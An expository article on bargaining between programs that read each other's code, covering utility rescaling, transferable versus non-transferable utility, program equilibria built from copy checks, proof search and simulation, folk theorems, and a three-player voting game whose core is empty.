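# Fairness and enforcement in bargaining between programs when utility cannot be transferred

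## Bargaining programs and payoffs that cannot be transferred

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can gain by working together in more than one way but disagree about which way is best. An employer and a trade union, for example, would both prefer any of a range of wages to a strike. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each side, on the idealised assumption that both are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. The question belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

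If the parties send computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's source code before acting, each party can make its conduct depend on what the other has actually committed to, without a court to enforce the promise. This makes many bargains possible, but someone still has to choose one. The choice is hardest when the parties have nothing like money to even out their gains afterwards.

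### A game and its picture

Ann and Ben want to spend an evening at the cinema. One cinema is showing a Western and the other a comedy, and each friend goes to one. Ann much prefers the Western, Ben prefers the comedy, and neither gets any benefit from going alone. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Ben goes to the Western | Ben goes to the comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the Western** | 12, 3 | 0, 0 |
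| **Ann goes to the comedy** | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

A game in payoff form (textbooks call it "normal form") consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and, for every combination of actions, a number giving each player's utility. Each player prefers outcomes that give them higher utility.

Players may also randomise, either independently (mixed play) or by acting on a shared random event (correlated play). If Ann and Ben each toss their own coin to choose a cinema, they miss each other half the time, and their average payoffs are 4 and 2.25. If they both follow the same coin toss, they always go to the same cinema, and their average payoffs double to 8 and 4.5.

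We can plot Ann's payoff on the horizontal axis of a graph and Ben's on the vertical. The table gives three points: (12, 3), (4, 6) and (0, 0). By choosing the odds of a shared lottery, the friends can reach any point of the triangle between these three and no point outside it. This triangle is the feasible set, meaning all the payoff combinations the players can reach. Its outer edge, the straight line from (12, 3) to (4, 6), is the Pareto frontier. From anywhere else in the triangle both friends could do better at once, but along this edge one can gain only if the other loses. If the friends flipped separate coins instead, the only points on the frontier they could reach are its two ends, because any independent mixture carries some risk that they end up apart.

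Bargaining theory also needs a starting point to measure gains from. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the players get if they reach no agreement. If Ann and Ben can't agree and each goes to the film they like, the disagreement point is (0, 0). A player's security value, by contrast, is the most that the player can guarantee, whatever the others do. Ann can secure 3 by going to the Western with probability 1/4 and to the comedy with probability 3/4. Her average payoff is then 3 whether Ben is at the Western (a quarter of 12) or at the comedy (three quarters of 4). Ben can secure 2 in the same way, by choosing the Western with probability 2/3.

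So the friends can fail to agree and each end up with less than they could have guaranteed themselves. Nash avoided this problem in 1950 by studying only situations in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Most games don't meet this condition, so a theory of bargaining must specify what "no agreement" means in them before it can measure anyone's gain.

### What a utility number measures

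Ann's payoffs represent her preferences over gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between the comedy with Ben for certain and a gamble that gives her the Western with Ben with probability 1/3 and an evening alone otherwise. Then the comedy lies a third of the way up from her worst outcome to her best. Payoffs of 0 for the evening alone, 4 for the comedy and 12 for the Western fit this preference, but so do 0, 1 and 3, or 100, 140 and 220. If a function u describes a person's preferences, then au + b describes them equally well for any positive a and any b. Replacing u with au + b is called rescaling.

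Rescaling is the only change that can be made to a player's utilities without misrepresenting their preferences. Squaring Ann's numbers, to 0, 16 and 144, would keep her films in the right order but place the comedy a ninth of the way up instead of a third, and so misstate which gambles she takes. Kaneko and Wooders make the same distinction in a handbook chapter, *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*. Utilities that only rank outcomes that are certain can undergo any increasing transformation, whereas utilities that represent preferences over lotteries can only be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Nash fixed the constant by setting each player's utility at the disagreement point to zero, but the multiplier can still be chosen separately for each player.

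This is why "we both gain 5" has no meaning on its own. Suppose a lottery gives each friend 5. Doubling all of Ben's numbers changes nothing about what he wants or would choose, but the same lottery then gives Ann 5 and Ben 10. Any plan that relies on comparing their payoffs has the same problem. If the friends set the odds of their lottery to make their payoffs equal, they see the Western with probability 2/11 (about 18%) using the printed table, but 4/7 (about 57%) after the doubling. The change of units alone switches the film they see most often from the comedy to the Western. Adding the payoffs also gives a result that depends on the units. The Western has the larger total in the printed table, 15 against 10, but tripling Ben's numbers gives the comedy the larger total, 22 against 21.

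In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions without money. In the trade that his rule selects, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash told his readers to regard the two utility functions as arbitrary, so these figures are no evidence that Bill got the better deal, although it is easy to read them that way.

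The payoff table records only each player's preferences over gambles, not how much each outcome affects their well-being. It could look exactly the same whether Ann and Ben cared equally about films or Ann cared passionately and Ben hardly at all. People often compare well-being without a theory, as when they judge that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mild cold is for another. But comparing the table's columns requires a further assumption, such as a common currency or a convention that each player's best available outcome counts as 1. The players then have to accept that assumption as well as the bargain.

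### With money and without it

The most convenient of these assumptions is that the friends can pay each other money. Suppose the payoffs in the table are in dollars, and each is the most that a friend would pay to have that evening instead of one alone. The Western is then worth 15 dollars to the pair, and the comedy is worth 10. Ann can pay Ben to come to the Western, and any payment between 3 and 8 dollars leaves both better off than they would be at the comedy. So they go to the Western, and that choice doesn't depend on how they share the 15 dollars.

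This is the case of transferable utility (TU), in which players can transfer payoff to one another at a fixed rate. The triangle in the picture expands to include every pair of payoffs that adds up to 15 or less, and its frontier becomes a line along which each dollar one friend loses is a dollar the other gains. Nash's rule then gives each friend a profit of $7.50, with Ann paying Ben $4.50. Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed other rules for two-player games, but Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that these rules and Nash's all coincide once the players can make side payments in money.

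Kaneko and Wooders explain that transferable utility requires two separate conditions. First, the rules must allow side payments. Second, each player's utility must equal the value of the outcome plus the money received, so that an extra dollar adds the same amount whichever outcome occurs and however much the player already has. The second condition is a fair approximation when the sums are small relative to the players' incomes. With lotteries, players must also care only about the average amount of money they get.

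Either condition can hold without the other. In one of their examples, three people vote by majority between two options. The first is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3, while the second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If votes can be sold, the group can choose the first option and have voters 1 and 2 pay 5 each to voter 3, for payoffs of (5, 5, 10). If the law forbids such payments, the only possible payoffs are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), even though all three value money as before. Choosing between the options with a fair coin would still give voters 1 and 2 an average of 5 each, but voter 3 would average only 7.5.

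Payoffs measured in money also don't show how much the money matters to each person. When Ann gives Ben a dollar, her payoff falls by 1 and his rises by 1, even if the dollar matters far more to him than to her. The total of 15 describes which divisions are possible, but it isn't the sum of their happiness, and Kaneko and Wooders warn against reading it that way.

Without money, the problem is one of non-transferable utility, or NTU. Ann cannot give Ben any of her enjoyment, so the friends can shift payoff towards him only by seeing the comedy more often. The game fixes the rate at which they can do this. Anywhere on the frontier, Ann gives up 8 of her units for every 3 that Ben gains. Since her units and his have no common measure, nobody can say whether that is a good rate. Nor can the friends first find the best evening and then divide the gain, because the odds they choose for the lottery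 fix both payoffs.

Real friends would probably take turns, or Ben would choose the restaurant. Adding these actions to the table makes a larger game, in which the friends have more ways to trade one thing against another. It is still an NTU game unless one of those things behaves like money for both of them.

With three or more players, coalitions also matter. A coalition is any subset of the players. Its members can coordinate their moves, and it has its own security value. With transferable utility (TU), that value is a single number, the total that the members can guarantee themselves whatever the outsiders do. With non-transferable utility (NTU), it is a set of payoff combinations, each with one payoff per member. Kalai's (2007) survey, *Games in Coalitional Form*, distinguishes the strength of coalitions relative to each other from the strength of players within a coalition. TU games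 isolate the strength of coalitions, while pure bargaining games, where nobody gains unless everyone agrees, isolate the strength of players. General NTU games combine the two and have been studied much less.

### Programs as players' representatives

In a program game, each player writes and submits a computer program. Each program takes the source code of the others as input and returns an action in the original game, and the players receive that game's payoffs for those actions. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, bases the idea on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to work by R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could do better by changing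 only their own program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models in this setting, calls program games "open-source games".

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, list situations the model might fit, including AI agents with visible code, smart contracts (agreements that software executes automatically) and institutions whose rules can be inspected. They also distinguish program games in which all programs receive the same stream of random numbers from those in which each has only a private stream. Ann's and Ben's programs can use the common stream in place of the shared coin. Both can look up the same number and pick the Western if it is below one half, so the friends always end up together.

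Whoever writes such a program faces two questions: which outcome the programs should aim for, and what makes each program keep to that outcome when its author might have gained by writing a different one. An answer to the first question that covers more than one game is a fairness rule, a function that takes a bargaining problem, with its feasible set and disagreement point, and returns one outcome. Economists call it a solution. "Fair" is a loose word for it, since some of these rules give more to players with more bargaining power, regardless of need. The second question is about enforcement, which is whatever makes it unprofitable for a player to depart from what was agreed. What a player could get by walking away may matter to both answers, so it may not be possible to pick a point on the frontier with a rule first and then write code that holds everyone there.

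## An unequal Prisoner's Dilemma shows what enforcement leaves open

Once Ann and Ben have agreed on a film, neither gains by going to the other cinema. Under many other agreements, a party can gain by breaking the deal. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the version below, the stakes are unequal, and Alice's payoff is listed first.

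| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Alice and Bob each start with a payoff of 2. If Alice cooperates, she loses 2 and Bob gains 6. If Bob cooperates, he loses 2 and Alice gains 3. Without programs, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since in every other cell at least one player gains by switching to defection. Each player's security value is 2, because defecting guarantees 2 and neither player can guarantee more.

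Mutual cooperation at (3, 6) is the obvious agreement, but there are others. The frontier has two straight edges that meet at that point. On the edge to (0, 8), Alice always cooperates and Bob sometimes defects, and on the edge to (5, 0), their roles are reversed. Alice might argue that because her cooperation brings Bob 6 and his brings her only 3, she should be free to defect half the time, which would give (4, 3). Bob could answer that his 6 units of utility can't be compared with her 3.

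### A program that looks for its own copy

Suppose the two settle on something. The simplest way to make it stick is for both to submit this program:

```
program AGREED(other_program, my_role, r):
    if other_program is identical to AGREED:
        if r < t:  play my_role's part of outcome X
        else:      play my_role's part of outcome Y
    else:
        defect
```

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1 that both programs receive, and t is a threshold that the programmers fix beforehand. To make the comparison, the program needs its own text, which it can get through quining, a standard trick for writing code that reproduces itself. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the version for plain mutual cooperation CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself.

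Suppose X and Y are both mutual cooperation. If Alice submits any other program, Bob's program defects, and she gets at most 2 instead of 3. Bob would likewise get at most 2 instead of 6 if he changed programs. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The same check works for a lottery in which both programs cooperate with probability 5/6 and Bob's alone defects with probability 1/6. Alice's average payoff is 2.5 and Bob's is 6.33. When r lands in the last sixth, Alice's program cooperates while Bob's defects, so she gets 0 and would rather have defected. But a program that defects only in that case has a different text, so Bob's program would defect against it every time, and her average would fall to 2 or less.

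Pushing the lottery further in either direction gives the full range:

| Agreement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always cooperates, Bob two times in three | 2 | 6.67 |
| Alice always cooperates, Bob five times in six | 2.5 | 6.33 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Bob always cooperates, Alice half the time | 4 | 3 |
| Bob always cooperates, Alice one time in three | 4.33 | 2 |

Every frontier point between the first and last rows is enforceable. Beyond those rows, one player would get less than 2 and would do better with a program that always defects. At the first and last rows, one player would do equally well with that program, so these points are still equilibria. Unlike in the cinema example, shared random bits are convenient here but not necessary, because along each edge only one player varies their action and could use a private coin.

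Points inside the frontier are enforceable too. Two programs that always defect remain in equilibrium at (2, 2), and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium in non-random actions survives when players submit programs instead. So the copy check adds infinitely many equilibrium outcomes to the game without removing the original bad one.

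### The folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that this pattern is general. His theorem covers payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently. A combination of such payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds optimally. This equals the security value in two-player games but can be higher with more players, because punishers who randomise separately may be less effective than punishers who act together. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that circulated before anyone published it. In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a counterpart for two-player games with conditional commitments of any kind, not only programs.

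In the cinema example with a shared coin, the condition doesn't exclude any point on the frontier, because each friend gets more than their security value even from watching the other's favourite film.

Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview. Each of two players can either defect, which raises their own payoff by 1, or cooperate, which raises the other's by 3. In one equilibrium, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 60% of the time, so they receive 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the second would always defect against any other program, leaving the first with at most 1. Oesterheld says that game theorists often treat folk theorems as good news, but he has mixed feelings because they amount to "anything can happen". A player can end up barely better off than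 under the worst punishment the others can inflict.

### Searching for proofs

A copy check breaks easily. If Bob's text has one extra space, or he writes "if different, defect; otherwise cooperate", the two programs no longer match and the players end at (2, 2), even though both intended the same rule. Much of the later research has focused on programs that respond to the other program's behavior rather than its exact text.

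Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a proof, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is much less clear what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev settled the question in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his argument. Let A be the statement that Alice's program cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's.

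1. Bob's program cooperates if there is a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each half. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
3. Reaching step 2 takes only a reading of the two programs and some elementary logic, so the formal system can prove the conclusion of step 2 itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Put "A and B" in the place of P. The system then proves "A and B", both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

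Real programs can't search forever, but the argument still holds if they check only proofs up to some large enough length. Duclaux and colleagues have verified this version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The two programs need not be written in the same language or use exactly the same formal system. Barasz and colleagues also built PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. Against a program that always cooperates, Alice would get 5 by submitting PrudentBot and 3 by submitting FairBot.

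The four steps don't depend on the outcome being mutual cooperation. For example, the plan could be that Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates only when the shared random number r is below one half. Each program searches for a proof that the other will follow this plan for every value of r, then plays its own part if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The same reasoning shows that the programs achieve payoffs of (4, 3), and that a player whose program departs from the plan gets at most 2. In an interview with AXRP, Oesterheld said that nobody had yet published a full folk theorem for proof-based programs, but he was fairly sure that one holds when the programs share random numbers.

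A result from Duclaux and colleagues illustrates that proof search is indifferent to payoffs. If we swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in two programs, including in the statements they try to prove, the two actions also swap in the result, because the programs never refer to payoffs. Applied to FairBot, the swap gives a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program, with enough room to search, defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Against FairBot, it cooperates while FairBot defects, which in the game above would give the FairBot player the best payoff in the table and the other player 0.

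Cousin it's *AI cooperation in practice* makes the same point with a puzzle about a single program. The program looks for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Cousin it concludes that the program returns 1. By the same reasoning, it would return 3 if 3 came first in the list.

### Simulation that is sure to stop

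Proving things about another program may be hopeless if that program is, say, a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Running it may still be possible. The natural idea is to run the other program, see what it does, and do the same, but two programs that both do this call each other forever. Oesterheld's remedy, from 2019, is a small chance of stopping:

```
program GROUNDED(other_program):
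    with probability ε:  cooperate
    otherwise:           run other_program against GROUNDED
                         and copy its action
```

When two of these programs play, each simulates the other in nested calls until one call takes the ε branch and cooperates. Every earlier call copies that action, so both players' programs cooperate. With ε at 1%, this takes 99 simulations on average.

Whether a player gains by deviating depends on ε. If Alice submits a program that always defects, Bob's program still cooperates with probability ε, so she gets 2 + 3ε, which is no better than 3 as long as ε is at most 1/3. Bob has more to lose by deviating, and his limit is 2/3. Differences in spacing and word order between the two programs no longer matter. Oesterheld has also shown that a proof-searching program and a simulating one will cooperate with each other, so Alice and Bob needn't agree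 on the mechanism.

The 2019 program responds only to a single action of the other player, which limits what it can enforce. Kovarik and Cooper, each writing with Oesterheld and Conitzer, have since found ways to give programs a longer memory. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates the players' whole situation, including the device itself, and shows them the result before they act. At each level the device has some chance, perhaps 1%, of refusing to simulate further. Only the outermost actions bring real payoffs. A player about to act can't tell whether they are in the outermost game or in a simulation that the others are watching, but a simulation is far more likely. If they defect, they will probably lose the others' cooperation in the real game.

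Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies. For any number of players, every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than their minimax value is an equilibrium if the chance of refusal is small enough.

The result also covers extortion. In one of Kovarik and colleagues' examples, a player must accept being the lone cooperator whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by 10, or face permanent defection. If Bob imposes this rule on Alice with a 1% chance of refusal, she is the lone cooperator about 10% of the time. Bob averages roughly 6.21 and Alice 2.69, which is still more than the 2 she would get by rebelling, so the arrangement holds. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to hand their decisions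 to such a device only if everyone gains over the usual outcome of the game. If the usual outcome is mutual defection, this condition rules out only the two end points of the enforceable frontier.

Cooper and colleagues don't use the device. Each of their programs receives a long sequence of random numbers and counts how many, T, come before the first one below ε. If T is zero, the program makes an opening move. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence, which puts them at earlier steps. This gives it a complete record of T imaginary rounds, to which it applies a strategy. The simulated programs have no information about how many rounds come after theirs, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

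Such programs can aim at (4, 3) by following a schedule in which Bob's program cooperates at every step and Alice's cooperates at about half of them. If either departs from the schedule, both defect from then on. In this game, each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, a schedule can support any outcome that the players can reach by randomising independently and that gives each of them more than their minimax value. The programs don't need shared random numbers to do this. In Alice and Bob's game, these outcomes include the whole enforceable frontier except its two ends, and whoever writes the schedule has to pick the point.

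### Three or more players

With a third player, simulation has problems that copy checks avoid. The first is that the programs may never finish running. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two new ones on average, so simulations multiply faster than the ε branch can end them. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with small ε the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε = 1%.

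The second difficulty is working out whom to punish. In one game, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 units from player 2 to player 3, do the reverse, or do nothing. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, all three get 6. Suppose player 2 defects and player 3 responds by defecting too. To deter player 2, player 1 has to take the 3 units from player 2, who defected first. But a program that simulates one opponent and sees it defect can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing another player's defection.

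The programs that first draw a step number solve both problems. They pass on a shortened sequence, so the simulations must end, and they keep the whole record, so they can identify who defected first. Cooper and colleagues obtain the full folk theorem for any number of players when the programs have access to a shared sequence of random numbers, again for payoffs strictly above the minimax values. In the transfer game, the programs don't need the shared sequence as long as ε is below 1/6.

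Another of their games shows that shared randomness can matter a great deal. Three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, up to two of them take 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If any two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer imposes a split that gives all three 9 each. Simulating programs can hold everyone to 10 each only if they share random numbers.

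The first pirate breaks the agreement by defecting with probability 3/4, using a part of her random sequence that stays the same in all the simulations a given opponent runs. Each of the others detects the defection at most three quarters of the time, and their detections are independent of each other and of what she really does. So one may hire a lawyer while the other detects nothing and cooperates, and a single lawyer is no use. Whichever punishment they choose, she averages at least 10.66 instead of 10. Cooper and colleagues extend the negative result to simulation-based programs in general, under a mild condition on how they halt. The old copy check would hold the pirates to 10 each without shared randomness, provided all three submitted identical text.

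So the choice of mechanism affects which outcomes can be enforced, at least in some games. The mechanism does not favor any one of those outcomes over another, and enforcing an unequal split of the gold requires only a different target in the code.

### Are fairness and enforcement separate problems?

The view that bargaining and enforcement are separate problems took shape on the forum LessWrong in 2009 and 2010. Wei Dai was discussing how two AI systems might make a deal binding by merging into one. A critic asked how there could be agreements to enforce before anyone had solved bargaining. Dai replied that he was assuming the parties had some way to reach agreements. He wanted to enforce those agreements without courts.

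Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, separated fairness from enforcement more sharply in 2009, when he asked how programs that can read each other should play an unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. The first task is to assign the players strategies that are fair together, and the second is to make the players carry them out. He argued that common random bits and a copy check are enough to enforce any outcome the players have accepted as fair. In 2010, when another participant hoped that proof search would lead further, Slepnev called fairness and enforcement "orthogonal issues" and complained that people were moving an old idea from one enforcement method to another and expecting fairness to result.

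The later theorems support his claim in Alice and Bob's case. Programs that use copy checks, proofs or simulations can all reach essentially the same part of the frontier, and in each case the programmer has to specify which point to aim for.

"Orthogonal" is a little too strong, for a reason that Dai raised in the same discussion. Suppose Alice has a third action, leaving, which gives her 3.5 and Bob 2 whatever Bob does. The frontier stays where it was, since (4, 3) is better for both of them than leaving. But no program can now hold Alice to mutual cooperation, which gives her only 3, so the enforceable part of the frontier shrinks to the segment between (3.5, 4.5) and (4.33, 2). Any rule based only on the frontier will sometimes choose an outcome that a player can do better by refusing. Slepnev's first proposal was a rule of that kind, and he conceded the point. A workable fairness rule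 has to respect the players' minimax values, so its author needs to know something about enforcement, but those limits still leave a whole segment to choose from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, objected to the framing. He denied that there is any outside standpoint from which to call an outcome good and fair. In his view, there are only agents trying to maximise their own utilities, who know that they all use the same decision procedure and that their choices are therefore correlated. Alice and Bob should, on this view, reach an outcome by reasoning from their own standpoints.

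In an equal Prisoner's Dilemma that may be enough. If each player knows that the other will do the same, they have only two cells to compare, and mutual cooperation is better for both. In the unequal game, two identical reasoners know that they will reach the same conclusion, but not which one. They could both conclude that (3, 6) is right, or both conclude that (4, 3) is. Yudkowsky himself named the extension to asymmetrical games as the open problem. Dai answered that Slepnev's scheme could serve as the shared procedure. Each player would work out what is good and fair for everyone who follows the procedure, then do its part, and leave out anyone who doesn't follow it. If so, the players still need a fairness rule, but under this objection it comes from their own reasoning instead of an outside judge.

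### The program that always asks for 9

A more hopeful idea in the 2010 exchange was that a program good enough at maximising its own utility might also settle bargaining. One could let it play every game against itself and define the results as fair. But Slepnev thought it very unlikely that every game has a canonical fair outcome, so he thought a maximiser that plays every game well must be very unlikely too.

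His test case was a division game. Two programs read each other's code, and each asks for a whole number of dollars. If the requests total $10 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The candidate maximiser plays the best symmetric outcome against its own copy and the best reply against a program that always does the same thing. So it asks for $5 against itself, which looks like a fair division.

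Now one author replaces the maximiser with a fixed program that ignores its input and always asks for 9. The other author's maximiser replies with 1, its best reply, so the author who switched gets 9 instead of 5. Two maximisers are therefore not in equilibrium. A maximiser and a fixed program are in equilibrium, at least if the maximiser turns down offers of nothing, and the division is then 9 to 1. If both authors use the fixed program, they both get nothing.

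A copy check would resist the attack. Suppose both players submit a program that requests 5 if the other program is identical and 10 if it isn't. A program that always requests 9 earns nothing against it. But the 5 was the programmer's choice. A program that requests 7 in the first seat and 3 in the second when it faces a copy, and 10 otherwise, would be just as stable.

The idea's defender replied that taking the 1 makes sense if the stubborn program is like a rock with a 9 painted on it that happened to be lying there. But if somebody wrote the program because they expected the maximiser to give way, then giving way is part of the reason the program exists, and taking the 1 is no longer obviously best. The defender couldn't turn this into a formal argument, but it has some force because the authors in a program game do write with one another in mind.

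In Alice and Bob's game, however, Alice can't work out which deals to refuse just by maximising her payoff against whatever Bob submits. Suppose she submits a program that does only that. Bob can submit one that cooperates 70% of the time if hers is certain to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Her best reply is to cooperate, which gives her 2.1 on average and Bob 6.6, because defecting would give her only 2. She could instead submit a program that refuses any deal worth less than 3 to her. This would lower her payoff by 0.1 against the program Bob has already written, but if he anticipates it, he has a reason to write a different one. She could also set the minimum at 4. To choose a minimum, she needs a view about which deals are worth refusing.

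## A three-player vote for a prize that no division can protect

When the players can pay one another, both questions look easier. In 2009, the year he drew the line between fairness and enforcement, Slepnev posted a program that he believed would settle them together in every game with transferable utility, for any number of players. He called it Freaky Fairness. The program returns a move and a list of payments to the other players, which it works out in four steps:

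1. Compute the security value of every subset of the players.
2. Compare the other programs with its own text. Exact copies are friends, and all other programs are enemies.
3. If there are no enemies, play its part in the outcome with the largest total payoff. Then make whatever payments give each player their Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint gain.
4. If there are enemies, play its part in the joint move that holds the enemies' combined payoff down to their security value.

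The program works best in cases like Alice and Bob's unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose their payoffs are in dollars. Together they can earn at most $9, by both cooperating, and each can guarantee $2 alone. The Shapley value gives each of them their own $2 plus half of the remaining $5. So Bob pays Alice $1.50 out of his $6, and both end with $4.50. The copy check enforces this division as it did the ones without payments.

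In Step 1, the program could instead measure a coalition's strength by its minimax value. Slepnev found that the two measures led to slightly different divisions in one small game. They are equal when both sides may randomise, so the program allows randomisation when it computes its values.

A reader objected to step 4, asking why the friends would punish instead of continuing to maximise their own profit. Slepnev answered that without the punishment a player could gain by switching programs. The doubt is much older than program games. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray quotes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory of coalitions, conceding that outsiders would more naturally try to raise their own payoff than to harm the coalition. They still assumed that outsiders would harm it, because threats put pressure on an opponent and because the method worked in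 examples. The assumption is better justified for programs, because code that a player has already submitted carries out its threat whether or not the player benefits.

### Paying each player their average contribution

In the calculation of the Shapley value, players join a group one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's security value. This amount depends on the order of arrival, so a player's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

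In a textbook example, Lena owns a left glove, and Rob and Rita each own a right glove. A matching pair sells for $300, and a single glove is worthless.

| Order of joining | Lena | Rob | Rita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, Rob, Rita | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Lena, Rita, Rob | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Rob, Lena, Rita | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Rita, Lena, Rob | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Rob, Rita, Lena | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Rita, Rob, Lena | 300 | 0 | 0 |
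| **Average** | **200** | **50** | **50** |

Lena gets the most because her glove is the scarce one, but Rob and Rita also get something because each sometimes completes the pair.

Lloyd Shapley derived the rule from three conditions, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. If some players never add anything to any group, the others share the whole value between them. Renaming the players changes only the names on the payments. If two games are added together, each player's payment in the combined game is the sum of their payments in the two. These are reasonable conditions for a fair division, but none requires that a group of players get as much as it could by leaving.

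Slepnev's proof that Freaky Fairness is stable had two parts. By step 4, players who submit other programs, alone or in a group, can't win more in total than their security value. He then argued that the Shapley value gives them at least that much if they submit Freaky Fairness. If so, no group has a reason to switch. The copies also waste nothing, because they always play the outcome with the largest total. For more than a year, this seemed to be a complete answer for games with money, provided one accepted the Shapley value as fair.

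### Two votes win

The forum user benelliott (2011) gave the counterexample in *Freaky unfairness*. Each of three players nominates one player, possibly themselves. Anyone with at least two nominations wins $300, and if each player gets exactly one, nobody wins. Without programs, nominating yourself is never worse than nominating someone else, so all three do it and nobody gets the prize.

Any two players can guarantee themselves $300 by both nominating the same member of the pair, and a player alone can guarantee nothing. In every order of joining, the second player therefore adds the full $300. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of $100. Three copies of Freaky Fairness all nominate the same copy, which then pays the other two $100 each.

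Suppose player 3 submits a different program. The other two players' copies nominate player 1, and player 3 gets nothing. If players 1 and 2 split the prize, they get $150 each, $50 more than if player 3 had also submitted a copy.

Two players who deviate together can also gain that extra $50 each. Players 1 and 2 can both submit programs that nominate player 1, with player 1's program paying half the prize to player 2, so that each gets $150 instead of $100. Player 3's copy of Freaky Fairness identifies both as enemies, but it has only one vote and can do nothing to them. Slepnev accepted the correction and added a note to his post that the result applied far less widely than he had thought.

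His mistake was in the second half of the proof, where he relied on superadditivity, which means that two separate groups can guarantee at least as much together as they can apart. When a player joins a group, superadditivity ensures that the group's value rises by at least what that player could guarantee alone, so the player's average contribution can't be less than that. But it doesn't protect pairs in the same way. When the players join in the order 1, 3, 2, all $300 goes to player 3, and players 1 and 2 get nothing, although as a pair they could have guaranteed the full prize. Over all six orders, they average $200 together.

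Replacing the Shapley value with a better rule doesn't help. The core of a game is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its security value. Call the three payments x₁, x₂ and x₃. A division in the core of this game would have to satisfy

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 300
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 300
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 300

Each payment appears twice, so adding the three inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 900. Satisfying every pair would take at least $450, but the prize is $300, so the core is empty.

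Bargaining over this prize can go on indefinitely. If players 1 and 2 plan to take $150 each, player 3 can offer player 2 $200 and keep $100. Player 1, now left with nothing, can offer player 3 an even split, and so on. In any division of the $300, at least one player gets $100 or more, so the other two get at most $200 between them and can do better by taking the full $300 together.

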